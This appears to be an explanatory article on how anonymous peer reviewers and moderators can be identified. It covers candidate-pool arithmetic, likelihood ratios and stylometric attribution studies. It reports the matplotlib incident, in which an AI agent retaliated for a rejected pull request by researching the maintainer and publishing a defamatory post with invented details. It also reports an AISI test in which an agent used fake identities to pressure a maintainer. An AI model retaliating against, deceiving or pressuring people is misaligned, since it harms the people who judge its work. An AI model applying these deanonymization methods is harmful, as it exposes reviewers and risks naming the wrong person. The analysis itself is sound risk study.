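# Deanonymization of anonymous reviewers and moderators by AI agents

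## Hidden reviewers and moderators, and why an AI agent might seek their names

Journals, online forums and software projects all rely on people who decide which contributions to accept, called gatekeepers here. A peer reviewer advises an editor to accept or reject a paper. A moderator removes a post or lets it stand. A maintainer, someone with the right to change a project's code, merges a proposed change or closes it. Many gatekeepers hide their names from the people they judge. This lets a junior researcher write frankly about a senior researcher's paper, and lets a moderator ban an angry user without that user contacting them at home.

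Deanonymization means identifying someone whose name has been withheld. Authors have long tried to guess who their harshest reviewer was, usually with little evidence beyond the review's tone and repeated citations to one laboratory. An AI agent, a language model that can search, use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal, could make such guesses more persistently and for many reviewers and moderators at once. Its success would depend heavily on the kind of anonymity involved.

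### Who is hidden from whom

In single-blind peer review, the reviewers see the authors' names but the authors do not see the reviewers'. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from the reviewers. The reviewer's exposure is about the same in both, because the authors receive an unsigned text and the editor or programme chair (the person who runs a conference's selection of papers) knows who wrote it. Some venues let the reviewers of a paper see one another's names, and some conferences publish the unsigned reviews on the open web, where anyone can study them.

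Forum moderators mostly work under usernames. Users can see everything posted under a moderator's username, the company that runs the platform may hold an email address and login records, and fellow moderators may or may not know the moderator's legal name. Some teams also send notices from a shared account so that a banned user cannot tell which moderator acted. Software projects similarly use team accounts to close requests or answer security reports, although many open-source maintainers use their own names. A shared account protects anonymity less than it seems to, because whoever wrote a reply must be among the people with access, and the list of those people is often short and sometimes public.

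People call all of these arrangements "anonymous", and the word covers three different conditions.

The first is having no name at all. No label links the text to any other, so a searcher has only the text itself and the circumstances in which it appeared. A review signed "Reviewer 2" comes close to this, as long as the label doesn't follow the same reviewer from one paper to the next.

A pseudonym is a lasting name, used in place of a legal one, that hides who a person is but lets readers see that their posts belong together. A moderator who mentioned their home town six years ago and their profession last spring has made both facts public under the same name, even if no one has yet combined them.

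A name can also be confidential, meaning that the organisers know it and keep it to themselves. Confidentiality depends on a database and the people with access to it, and it can coexist with either of the other conditions. For example, a conference reviewer is usually nameless to the authors but known to the chair. Confidentiality can also fail without anyone investigating. In November 2025, a software fault exposed reviewers' names at OpenReview, a site on which many machine-learning conferences run their reviewing.

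### Measuring an identification

Someone trying to name a hidden reviewer or moderator starts with a candidate pool, which is everyone who could be that person given what the searcher knows. For a review in a narrow subfield, the pool may be a few dozen people. Linking means showing that two texts or accounts belong to the same person, without necessarily naming them. Several linked reviews give the searcher more evidence than one does. Stylometry identifies authors by measurable writing habits, such as punctuation or choice among common words. Text normalization counters stylometry by rewriting a text in a common style so that personal habits disappear.

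A likelihood ratio expresses the weight of a single clue as how many times more probable the clue is if one candidate wrote the text than if someone else did. Suppose one researcher uses the word "whilst" in half of her reviews and other researchers use it in one in twenty. An unsigned review containing "whilst" then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in her favour (0.5 divided by 0.05). This does not make her the probable author, because ten times a very small chance is still small. The clue is therefore far more useful with five candidates than with five hundred.

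Three more terms, abstention, precision and recall, describe how well a whole system performs. Suppose a conference has 120 reviewers, each of whom wrote one review. Of these reviewers, 100 have enough signed public writing to be identifiable, and the other 20 have left no usable trace. An identification system run on all 120 reviews names a person for 40 of them. It names nobody for the other 80 because the evidence is weak, which is called abstention. Of the 40 names, 36 are correct. Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the system correctly identifies, here 36 out of 100, or 36%.

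If the system is not allowed to abstain, it must name a writer for all 120 reviews, and it gets 54 right. Recall rises to 54%, but precision falls to 45%. The other 66 reviews get a wrong name, including all 20 whose writers the system could not have found.

Precision and recall both matter to a programme chair because they describe different harms. At 36% recall, someone who wants revenge on a particular reviewer will probably fail to identify them, but someone willing to expose any reviewer they can find needs only high precision. A system that rarely abstains also does much of its harm by naming people who had no part in the decision, and a false accusation is no less harmful than a correct one.

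### The matplotlib case

Much of the reason to think that an AI agent might target a gatekeeper comes from one episode in February 2026 involving matplotlib, the most widely used plotting library for Python, which volunteers maintain. The fullest account is by the person targeted, Shambaugh (2026), who describes the episode and what he later learned in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three follow-up posts under the same title.

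The project had been flooded with poor machine-written code, and its maintainers had adopted a rule that a human who understands the change must stand behind any new contribution. On Tuesday 10 February, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with wide access to the internet. Benchmarks suggested a speed gain of about 36%, according to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request because of the rule and because he had written up the task as an exercise for beginners, spending longer on the write-up than the fix would have taken him. Shambaugh explained afterwards that the maintainers later decided the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the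 machine running the code to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted anyone's version.

The agent then searched his record of contributions for material to support a charge of hypocrisy, looked for personal information about him on the wider web, and published a post of about 1,100 words under his full name and account handle. In the post, it attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented some invented details as fact. It linked to the post on the closed request, adding "Judge the code, not the coder." In a second post it listed lessons, one of which began "Research is weaponizable". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the attack to 11 February. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reports that an apology appeared the same day, and the agent continued submitting code to other projects.

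The attack had some effect. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person who was also the target, but it fits with how hard it is for a passing reader to check a well-told grievance.

### What the operator did

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the person running the agent came forward in mid-February, still anonymously, and called the whole thing a "social experiment". In a statement that Shambaugh reproduced at length, the operator described supervising the agent very loosely. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own routine, and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests,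 the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. The statement as printed includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond"; the context suggests that a "not" is missing, but this is uncertain. The operator said their only guidance after the backlash was that the agent should act more professionally. The agent stayed online for six days after the attack, and the statement does not explain why.

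The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a programming god and included instructions to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down", but it contained nothing about attacking anyone. Its one firm rule included a ban on leaking private matters, but that ban didn't cover searching a maintainer's public record.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a human was posing as one. He supported the first explanation with the agent's activity log. In his reconstruction, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. He also thought the research and the long posts had come too fast for a person working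 by hand. But the operator could have sent instructions at any point in those 59 hours, and the only public logs are of the agent's actions on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the case, thought it looked like something such an agent might do unprompted, but added that prompting one to do it would be trivial. The 75% figure is an informed guess, not a measurement, made by the person attacked after studying the evidence closely.

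While weighing the evidence, Shambaugh did some amateur stylometry. He compared the operator's spelling mistakes and wandering sentences with the agent's tidy prose, and noticed that the two used different apostrophe characters. He also came across clues to the operator's location and background, but chose not to publish them.

### What was missing from the case

Shambaugh reviewed code for matplotlib under his real name, so the agent did not have to unmask him and could use his name to look up his record. If the project had hidden him behind a shared account, the agent could still have complained about the decision, and perhaps about the project as a whole, but it could not have written a story about one man's hypocrisy without that man's record. An agent that wanted to attack a hidden reviewer or moderator in the same way would therefore have to find their name first. Shambaugh raised a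 similar concern when he asked how many people have reused usernames across sites with no idea that an AI could connect them.

A second incident occurred during testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent used fake identities to pressure a real open-source maintainer to approve harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it warned that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

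There seems to be no documented case of an agent unmasking an anonymous gatekeeper in order to retaliate. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a reviewer who receives a hostile message may never learn how the sender found their name, and may have good reasons not to publicise the message. The threat is still an inference, though not a large one, from two abilities shown separately. Agents have researched and pressured gatekeepers whose identities were already visible, and in experiments they have identified the people behind some pseudonymous accounts.

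### An agent's own initiative and a person's use of an agent

An agent acts on its own initiative when it targets a gatekeeper without being told to, while pursuing another goal such as getting its code merged. A person uses an agent when they want the name and have the agent search for it. The matplotlib operator's account, if true, is closer to the first case, though someone who gives an agent a combative character and a blog and then doesn't supervise it still contributes to what it does.

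Shambaugh has argued that whether an agent acted alone or a person directed it matters less than people think, since either way harassment has become easy and hard to trace. That is probably right for the target, but the difference has practical consequences for someone running a review process. An agent acting alone may be triggered by the rejection itself, without anyone holding a grudge, and the risk grows with the number of agents submitting work. The agent may also publish a name that no human has checked. A person has a motive that lasts for months and private knowledge, such as who asked a pointed question at a workshop, both of which an agent may lack, but a person can also fear consequences.

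Those consequences depend on someone being able to find the person. GitHub told The Register that whoever sets up a machine account is responsible for what it does, but the account requires only a valid email address, and reporters who wrote to the address linked to this account got no reply. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of accountability for AI agents, uses the matplotlib incident as one of three public sources on OpenClaw. Where the sources show no sign of a given obstacle to accountability, the study records it as "not detected" and leaves open that real deployments may contain it.

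Holding someone accountable for an agent is easier in peer review than in open-source software or on a forum, where a moderator dealing with a week-old account has nobody to ask. Even under double-blind rules, the programme chair knows who submitted a paper and can ask those authors to account for an agent working on their behalf, whether or not they told it to look for the reviewer.

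## Estimating how many people it could be

How easily an anonymous reviewer or moderator can be identified depends first on how many people could have made the same decision. If a software project has only one maintainer, closing requests from an account named after the project does not hide that person, and nobody needs stylometry or an AI agent to identify them. Reviewers for a specialist journal are not much harder to identify if three laboratories do most of the work in the field.

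Forums have two pools of candidates, which are easy to confuse. When eight moderators share one account, a banned user who wants to know which of them acted has eight usernames to choose from. If the user wants the legal name behind one of those usernames, the pool is everyone who might use the site. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, estimate that someone searching a platform such as Reddit would still have about a million candidates after some filtering. Being part of a small team can therefore do little to hide which member acted, even when the members' legal names are hard to find. Someone who cannot tell which of three maintainers closed a request can also harass all three, a risk that the size of the pool does not measure.

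### What shrinks the pool

A conference reviewer starts in a larger pool of candidates, but many can be ruled out quickly. Suppose a conference names its 60 committee members and bars them from reviewing papers by their colleagues and recent co-authors. The authors know their own conflicts of interest, and an outsider can work out most of them from employers and publication records. If ten members have a conflict, 50 remain. Expertise usually rules out more people than conflicts do. A review that finds a gap in a specialised proof probably came from someone who works with such proofs, and publication records might narrow the 50 to 12.

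Language can reduce the number of candidates again. At a journal that accepts reviews in two languages, a review in one of them rules out everyone who can't write it. Where all reviews are in English, spelling and idiom only make some candidates more likely than others, since people from many countries write "colour" and some of them write it because of a spellchecker.

A searcher who rules out candidates for lacking expertise in a paper's topic may remove the true reviewer, because chairs who are short of reviewers assign papers to people outside their specialty. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) studied the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) 2023 conference, whose review form let reviewers rate their expertise as low as "No familiarity". Once the true reviewer has been removed, later evidence can only help the searcher choose among people who did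 not write the review.

Authors often treat requests to cite particular papers as strong evidence of a reviewer's identity. If Reviewer 2 wants three papers by one researcher added, the authors suspect that researcher. A political scientist writing for Good Authority, a politics site, describes a case where this inference would have been wrong. The political scientist had refereed a manuscript that overlooked their own work, and deliberately didn't mention the omission. The other referee, in a negative and ill-tempered report, brought up the missing work about half a dozen times. An author relying on citation requests would have attributed that report to the political scientist.

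Some large-scale evidence also suggests that the clue is weak. Barnett's *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* covers more than 37,000 reviews at four journals and finds that reviewers who asked for citations to their own work were less likely to recommend acceptance. According to eLife's *Coercive citations*, a short account of the same study, the pattern was similar among reviewers who asked for citations to other people's work. So a harsh review that asks for citations to a researcher's work does not particularly suggest that this researcher wrote it.

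A chair should count the pool of candidates twice, first using only public information and then using what an author with inside knowledge might know. An author who sits on the same committee, for example, may know who handles which topics and may have old reviews by the same people to use as writing samples.

### From a pool to a probability

With 12 candidates and no reason to favour any of them, each has a prior probability (the probability before further evidence) of 1/12, or about 8%. Suppose the searcher compares the review with the candidates' published writing and finds that its style is 20 times as likely if Candidate A wrote it as if any one of the others did (a likelihood ratio of 20).

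Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, is simplest with odds. The prior odds on Candidate A are 1 to 11. Multiplying them by 20 gives odds of 20 to 11, which is a probability of 20/31, or about 65%. Someone who made accusations at this level of confidence would name the wrong person about one time in three.

Among 10,000 candidates, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 20:9,999, which is still a probability of only about 0.2%. Suppose Candidate A always writes in this style and other people do so one time in twenty. If every other candidate wrote one review, about 500 of the 9,999 reviews would be in the same style, compared with an expected number of about 0.5 among the 11 others in the smaller pool.

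For N equally likely candidates and a likelihood ratio of L, the general formula is:

Probability = L / (L + N − 1)

The favourite becomes more likely than not once L exceeds N − 1, so halving the pool helps a searcher about as much as doubling the strength of the evidence.

| Candidates | Probability when the likelihood ratio is 20 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 36 |
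| 12 | 65% | 99 |
| 60 | 25% | 531 |
| 500 | 4% | 4,491 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 89,991 |

The formula also gives the strength of the citation clue. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers ask for a citation to their own work in 20% of reviews and to any particular colleague's work in 5%. The likelihood ratio is 4, and among 12 candidates the cited researcher has a 27% chance of being the reviewer. For a referee who avoids mentioning their own work, like the one at Good Authority, the ratio is below 1, so a request to cite that referee's work is evidence that someone else wrote the review.

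Papers usually have several reviewers, so knowing that someone reviewed a paper doesn't establish which review they wrote. If three of the 12 candidates reviewed the paper, Candidate A has a one in four chance of being among them but only a one in twelve chance of having written the hostile review. If the paper's author later learns that A was a reviewer, the probability that A wrote the hostile review rises only to one in three without other evidence, though the author may take the news as confirmation.

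### When the writer is not on the list

All of this assumes the true reviewer is one of the 12. But committee members often pass a paper on to a sub-reviewer, such as a student or an outside expert, whose name may not appear on the committee list. If there is a 30% chance that an unlisted sub-reviewer wrote the review, the 12 candidates share the remaining 70%, so each starts at about 5.8%.

The style evidence multiplies Candidate A's share by 20, which gives 1.17. The shares of the other 11 candidates (0.64 in total) and the unknown sub-reviewer (0.30) stay the same. Candidate A now has 1.17 out of 2.11, or about 55%, down from 65%. The match with Candidate A's style counts against an unknown sub-reviewer just as it counts against the other 11, so multiplying 65% by 70% gives a figure that is too low, 45%.

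If q is the probability that the writer is outside the pool, the formula becomes:

Probability = (1 − q) × L / ((1 − q) × (L + N − 1) + q × N)

This treats a sub-reviewer as no more likely than anyone else to write like Candidate A. That may be wrong if the sub-reviewer is A's student and learned to write reviews from her.

A 30% chance of a sub-reviewer is reasonable. Shah reports that at ITCS 2023, the 40 committee members wrote 405 reviews and 315 external reviewers wrote another 361, which is 47% of the total. With q at 47%, Candidate A's probability falls to about 48%. The same figures show that candidates are rarely equally likely to begin with. Committee members wrote about ten reviews each and external reviewers wrote just over one, so, before any other evidence, a given committee member was about nine times as likely as a given external reviewer to have written a particular review.

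### Clues that depend on each other

Searchers usually use more than one clue, and they are tempted to multiply the likelihood ratios. Two clues with ratios of 5 and 4 give a combined ratio of 20 if they are independent, meaning that for any given writer, the presence of one clue doesn't change the probability of the other. Many clues about a person are not independent.

Suppose a review contains "colour", "behaviour" and "analyse", and each spelling is five times as probable from Candidate A, who trained in Britain, as from the other 11 candidates. Multiplying the three ratios gives 125 and a 92% probability for Candidate A, which is much too high. People who write "colour" nearly always write "behaviour" and "analyse" too, so after seeing one of these spellings the searcher learns almost nothing from the others. The combined ratio is still about 5, and the correct probability is about 31%.

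The right procedure is to multiply the ratio for the first clue by the ratio for the second clue among texts that already contain the first. In the spelling example, that second ratio is about 1. For the same reason, a searcher can't use a clue twice. A searcher who has used expertise to cut 50 candidates to 12 can't then count the review's expert tone in favour of one of them, because all 12 are experts. A review's harshness and its request for citations also can't count as two separate clues, because Barnett found that they tend to occur together.

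Language models can make this mistake while sounding persuasive. Lermen and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented pair of film comments, which the model matches because both mention the same actor, a rooftop scene and neon lighting. The model's output calls these "three specific details unlikely to co-occur by chance". But all three belong to one scene, and anyone who remembers it might mention them together. An invented example doesn't show how often models make this mistake, but a chair who receives a confident accusation with a long list of matching details should ask how many of them have a common cause.

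It is more reliable to run the whole method on texts with known writers and count its mistakes, because nobody can work out every dependence by hand.

### How often the names are right

Lermen and colleagues give a formula that turns those mistakes into precision, including for cases where the right person is missing from the pool:

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

- π (the Greek letter pi, here a probability) is the fraction of hidden people who are in the candidate pool at all.
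- TPR, the true positive rate, is recall, with the people in the pool counted as the identifiable ones.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the fraction of the people in the pool for whom the system names someone else.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the fraction of the people outside the pool for whom the system names anyone, when it should have abstained.

The formula divides the number of correct names by the number of all names given. Suppose a system has a TPR of 50%, an FMR of 3% and an FPIR of 2%. If everyone is in the pool (π = 1), precision is 50/53, or about 94%.

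If only a tenth of the hidden people are in the pool, π is 0.1. Out of 1,000 hidden people, 100 are then in the pool, and the system names 50 of them correctly and 3 wrongly. It also gives wrong names for 18 of the 900 outside the pool. So 50 of the 71 names it gives are correct, a precision of about 70%. At π = 0.01, precision is only about 20%. The system's error rates are the same in all three cases, but as π falls, more of the hidden people are outside the pool, where any name the system gives is wrong.

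For a conference with many sub-reviewers, the loss of precision is much smaller than this. With the same invented error rates, a system searching only the 40 committee members of ITCS 2023 would correctly name the writers of about 202 of the 766 reviews and give wrong names for about 19, a precision of about 91%. It could not identify the writers of almost half of the reviews, because sub-reviewers wrote them. Low values of π matter more on forums, where a searcher may be checking a moderator's posts against a set of people that probably does not include the moderator.

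Most of the tests by Lermen and colleagues assume that π is 1. In one, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed direct identifiers from the forum accounts and had language models look for the account belonging to each profile's owner. At 90% precision, the system found 90% of the accounts in pools of 10, 68% in pools of 1,000 and 55% in a pool of about 89,000. The search went from a known person to a pseudonymous account, which is the reverse of unmasking. People who publicly link their accounts are also probably easier to match than people who hide their identity.

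This decline is much gentler than the table above would suggest, probably because an active forum account can reveal an employer, a city, a university and a set of hobbies. Together, these facts can have a likelihood ratio in the millions, which is enough to identify someone in almost any pool. A single review contains far less evidence, so the reviewer's anonymity depends much more on the size of the pool.

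Lermen and colleagues also varied π, using Reddit users whose comment histories they had split into earlier and later parts. They report that the system still found at least 9% of the findable people at 90% precision when only one in 10,000 had a match. This claim goes further than the test can support. The test included about 5,000 people with no match, and at that value of π a single wrong guess among them would have cut precision to about 4%, so the result must come from a setting at which the system made no wrong guesses about those people. Zero errors in 5,000 is encouraging for a searcher, but it is consistent with both an error rate of one in a million, which the claim requires, and a rate of one in 10,000, which would make the claim false. They note that their measure varies widely when π is small.

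### How well people guess

Since at least 1996, researchers have asked whether authors can identify their referees. Wessely, Brugha and colleagues studied the question that year with a questionnaire survey (*Do authors know who refereed their paper?*). These guesses are hard to score because authors seldom find out whether they were right.

Editors are among the few people who can check an author's guess about who reviewed a paper. The writer at Good Authority recalls a former editor of the *American Political Science Review* who received many letters from authors claiming that a particular referee had long held a grudge against them. Almost all of the letters named the wrong person. This recollection is second-hand and gives no count, and authors angry enough to write to the editor may guess worse than others do. Still, it fits the arithmetic, since a remembered grudge makes one candidate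 stand out without making that candidate much more probable.

There are better figures for the opposite task, in which reviewers guess who wrote an anonymous paper. In *How blind is blind review?*, Yankauer (1991) asked 312 reviewers for the *American Journal of Public Health* to identify the author and institution of a manuscript they had reviewed. They claimed to know in 47% of 614 opportunities, and 16% of those claims were wrong, so they were right in 39% of all cases. The usual clue was the authors' references to their own work.

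Later results are broadly similar, though reviewers in computer science guess less often. Times Higher Education's *Objections to double-blind peer review ‘unfounded’* (2018) reports that in an experiment at three software and programming conferences in 2016, 74% to 90% of reviewers made no correct guess, and that people who called themselves experts in the paper's field did significantly better than the rest. Shah, summarising what appears to be the same experiment, reports that 70% to 86% of reviews contained no guess. Of the reviews that did contain a guess, 72% to 85% named at least one author correctly.

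In Shah's own data from ITCS 2023, reviewers said they had no idea who the authors were in 56% of the 451 reviews he analysed, had a reasonable guess in 19%, and knew in 24%, for example because they had seen a talk or a public draft. Nobody checked these answers. Some doubt seems to remain even in a small field. In a 2012 survey of 519 reviewers in one small biomedical specialty, *Attitudes Toward Blinding of Peer Review and Perceptions of Efficacy* found that half did not suspect who the author was, and 19% believed they could tell.

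People in these studies mostly abstained when they had little evidence, and were usually right when they did guess. An author trying to name a reviewer has a harder task. Reviewers don't present their reviews at workshops or post drafts of them under their own names, and a review has no reference list full of the writer's own papers. A paper also has several authors, and naming any one of them counted as a success in the computer science experiment, whereas a review generally has one writer. The 72% to 85% range is therefore not a good estimate of how often authors' suspicions about reviewers are right.

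### Software that names the authors of papers

Computer scientists have been automating the task of identifying who wrote an anonymous paper for more than twenty years. Their work identifies authors, not reviewers, though people sometimes cite it as proof that AI has broken anonymous review. *The Myth of Double-Blind Review Revisited* (Caragea, Uban and Dinu, 2019) describes an early study from 2003, in which Hill and Provost used only the list of references. They reached an accuracy of up to 60% for the most prolific tenth of authors, with self-citations as an important clue.

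In *What You Submit Is Who You Are* (2014), Payer, Huang and colleagues used writing style and topic as well as references to identify authors. They collected 3,894 papers from 17 computer science conferences, removed the names from some of them, and trained classifiers on the rest to recognise 1,405 authors who each had at least three papers in the collection. The system ranked these candidates for each nameless paper. Its first choice was one of the paper's authors in 39.7% of cases, and its top ten included at least one of them in 65.6%.

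The ranking may be more useful to a searcher than the first choice alone. It narrows 1,405 candidates to ten, with about a one in three chance that none of the ten is an author. A person or an agent could then look for other evidence about those ten.

Accuracy rose in later work, partly because the candidates were easier to identify. Caragea and colleagues used neural networks to name authors at two computational linguistics conferences, reaching 87% accuracy for ACL and 78% for EMNLP, but only among the 100 most prolific authors at each. Those 100 were fewer than 2% of the 6,565 people who had published at ACL, of whom only 922 had written the three papers needed to be included.

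Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *AI can crack double blind peer review*, used a model to identify a paper's author from its text and references. They report in Social Science Space's *Maintaining Anonymity in Double-Blind Peer Review During the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that it identified the correct author for three out of four papers in a set with over 2,000 possible authors, and for more than 85% when the author had over 100 publications. The candidates were all established researchers with at least a few dozen papers.

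A searcher can learn nothing from these experiments about someone who has not published enough to be in the training data, a limit Payer and colleagues state for their own system. This matters for the precision formula because the high accuracy figures come from tests in which the true author was always among the candidates. That would not be the case at a conference where students write many of the reviews.

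A review also contains less evidence of who wrote it than a paper does. It is much shorter (the median review at ITCS 2023 was 425 words), and it lacks the reference list that helps so much in attributing papers, apart from the occasional request to cite something. A project at the Technion (2021), an Israeli technical university, set out to train on articles and then attribute reviews, but reported that nobody had a collection of reviews with known writers to test against. However, most committee members have signed papers that are publicly available, and these can serve as samples of each candidate's topics and prose. Senior researchers with long publication records, who make up much of the typical committee, leave the most material to compare.

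## Recognising a reviewer by writing style

A searcher can use a committee member's signed writing as evidence only if some writing habits carry over from one text to the next. Most of these habits are small preferences that writers don't notice. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which people use in different proportions. Several hundred such preferences together can single out one writer, though any one of them reveals almost nothing about who wrote a text. Statisticians used this approach in the early 1960s to work out who wrote the disputed Federalist papers.

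Peer reviews are harder to attribute because they are short, technical and often hurried. In *Herbert West* (2011), Nanavati, Taylor and colleagues tested whether simple, freely available software could still recognise reviewers. They imagined an author who had served on a programme committee, kept the signed reviews of fellow members, and later received an unsigned review from one of them.

### From counted phrases to a name

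The software first breaks each reviewer's known reviews into single words and runs of two and three words. It reduces words to their roots, so that "argue" and "argued" count as the same word, but it keeps contractions and punctuation. A reviewer who always puts a comma before the last "and" in a list therefore has a high count for the pair ", and".

Raw counts would mostly pick out phrases that every reviewer uses, such as "the paper". Nanavati and colleagues instead scored phrases with tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". This multiplies how often one person uses a phrase by a weight that shrinks as the phrase becomes more common among everyone. Versions of the formula differ, but a typical one is:

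Score = uses by this reviewer × log₂(number of reviewers / number of reviewers who use the phrase)

Suppose there are 16 reviewers with equally long samples, and one of them, Reviewer A, has these habits:

| Phrase | Uses by Reviewer A | Reviewers who use it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the paper" | 150 | 16 | 150 × 0 = 0 |
| "lastly" | 12 | 4 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| "particularily" (misspelled) | 8 | 1 | 8 × 4 = 32 |

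The misspelling scores highest although Reviewer A uses it least. The weighting also removes much of the influence of subject matter. If every reviewer reviews a paper about anonymity, they all use the word "anonymity" and it scores zero. The weighting works less well when only one reviewer handles papers on a subject, because that subject's vocabulary then looks like a personal habit.

For each reviewer, the software kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases, minus any that scored too low to be useful, and passed them to a naive Bayes classifier. The classifier uses the samples to estimate how likely each reviewer is to use each phrase. It then multiplies the probabilities for the phrases in the unsigned review and picks the reviewer with the highest product.

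Suppose Reviewer A writes "lastly" in 40% of her reviews and "easy to follow" in 10%, while Reviewer B writes "lastly" in 5% and "easy to follow" in 30%. For a review containing both phrases, multiplying the rates gives 4% for A (0.4 × 0.1) and 1.5% for B (0.05 × 0.3). If A and B are the only candidates and were equally likely to begin with, there is a 73% chance that A wrote the review.

The classifier is "naive" because it treats the phrases as independent clues, which is the same mistake as multiplying the evidence from several British spellings. "Easy to follow" contains "easy to" and "to follow". If all three phrases are on the list, the classifier counts a likelihood ratio of 3 in B's favour three times, turning it into 27. The right reviewer often still comes first, but the probabilities are too extreme. A chair who receives an accusation with "99.9% probability" from such a program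 should trust the ranking more than the number.

### Results on real reviews

Nanavati and colleagues asked permission before using anyone's reviews. Students in two graduate classes had each reviewed at least 20 papers, and about two-thirds of the committee members at two conferences agreed to take part.

| Reviews from | Reviewers | Total words | Words per reviewer (approx.) | Average review (words) |
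|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 9 | 125,138 | 13,900 | 424 |
| Second class | 16 | 225,067 | 14,100 | 403 |
| First conference | 17 | 45,619 | 2,700 | 217 |
| Second conference | 14 | 43,922 | 3,100 | 488 |

For the second class, the classifier identified the right student for 82% of reviews when trained on half of the texts, and for 85% when trained on four-fifths. Random guessing among 16 students would be right about 6% of the time. Nanavati and colleagues judged the method viable on every set except the first conference. *Are 140 Characters Enough?* (2014), a later study of Twitter posts, credits what appears to be the same work with 91% accuracy, which is higher than any figure Nanavati and colleagues state in their text.

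The phrases that gave reviewers away were mostly ordinary. One student in the second class habitually misspelled "particularly" and began sentences with "Lastly," and "Indeed,". Another wrote "visualisation" and "easy to follow", and a third used the headings "Pros" and "Cons" and the word "awesome". Phrases that reviewers used to praise a paper or soften a criticism were especially distinctive. A few of the top phrases, such as "slowdown factor", seem to reflect a paper's subject more than the reviewer's style, so they might not help identify the same reviewer on a different kind of paper.

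The first conference had the shortest reviews, and seven of its 17 reviewers had written fewer than 2,500 words in total. Samples that small are a poor guide to a person's habits. A phrase used once in every 2,000 words has about a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words, but should appear about seven times in 14,000. A phrase used once by accident can also look like a habit. These reviewers also made the others harder to classify. When Nanavati and colleagues removed them, accuracy rose by more than they expected from having fewer candidates. Six reviews of the median length at ITCS 2023 would total about 2,500 words.

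Some of the 17 reviewers were much easier to recognise than others, so an average accuracy can hide how badly exposed a few people are. The classifier also had to choose someone every time from a list that always included the true writer, whereas a real committee list may not include them.

### Committee members who keep old reviews

The samples in this experiment were signed reviews, which outsiders rarely have. Committee members often have them, because many conferences let members read each other's named reviews during discussion. Someone who serves on several committees can save hundreds. A searcher could also try to match unsigned reviews with each other, but a match with a signed review directly provides a name.

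The same people also tend to serve together repeatedly. Nanavati and colleagues counted whom the committee members of a 2011 security workshop had served with at twelve systems and security conferences over the previous five years. One member could have seen reviews by more than 80% of another conference's 2011 committee. Co-authors who pooled the reviews they had seen might cover the whole committee.

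These figures show who could have collected reviews, not whether anyone kept them, and Nanavati and colleagues reported the conferences where each person's overlap was greatest. But the threat is easy to overlook, because the person best placed to identify a reviewer is a trusted colleague who got the samples without doing anything unusual. An outsider would have to use doctoral theses, technical blogs or the signed reviews that some venues publish.

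### One blog among 100,000

Nanavati and colleagues never had more than 23 candidates, even after combining the two classes. A year later, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) applied stylometry to 100,000 blogs in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. They usually removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had software look for the blog they came from. The software described each post with about 1,200 measurements, such as how often capitalised words appeared and how many words occurred only once. The only specific words it counted were "function words" such as "the" and "since", so that it would not simply match posts by topic.

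The software's first choice was right in just over 20% of cases, and the right blog was in its top 20 in about 35%. When it could abstain, precision rose to over 80% and recall fell by half. For every 1,000 anonymous authors, it would then name about 125, roughly 100 of them correctly. These figures appear in both the paper's abstract and Narayanan's account.

This was impressive for 2012, when most earlier studies had used no more than a few hundred candidates. It also showed that a searcher doesn't need to start with a short list, provided that the collection includes samples of the right person's writing, as it always did in these tests.

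### When the samples are a different kind of writing

Most people who want to name a reviewer have no signed reviews to compare with and must use papers, blog posts or emails. These are harder to match to a review because style changes with the setting. Narayanan and colleagues tested this effect with about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair by one person, treating one blog as anonymous and searching for the other. Accuracy fell from 20% to about 12%. At half that recall, slightly more than half of the names were correct.

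Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) found a larger drop in accuracy with blog posts, tweets and Reddit comments. Standard methods were right 83.5% of the time when the known and unknown texts were of the same kind, and 34.3% when they were of different kinds. Methods adapted to the problem raised the latter figure to as much as 70%.

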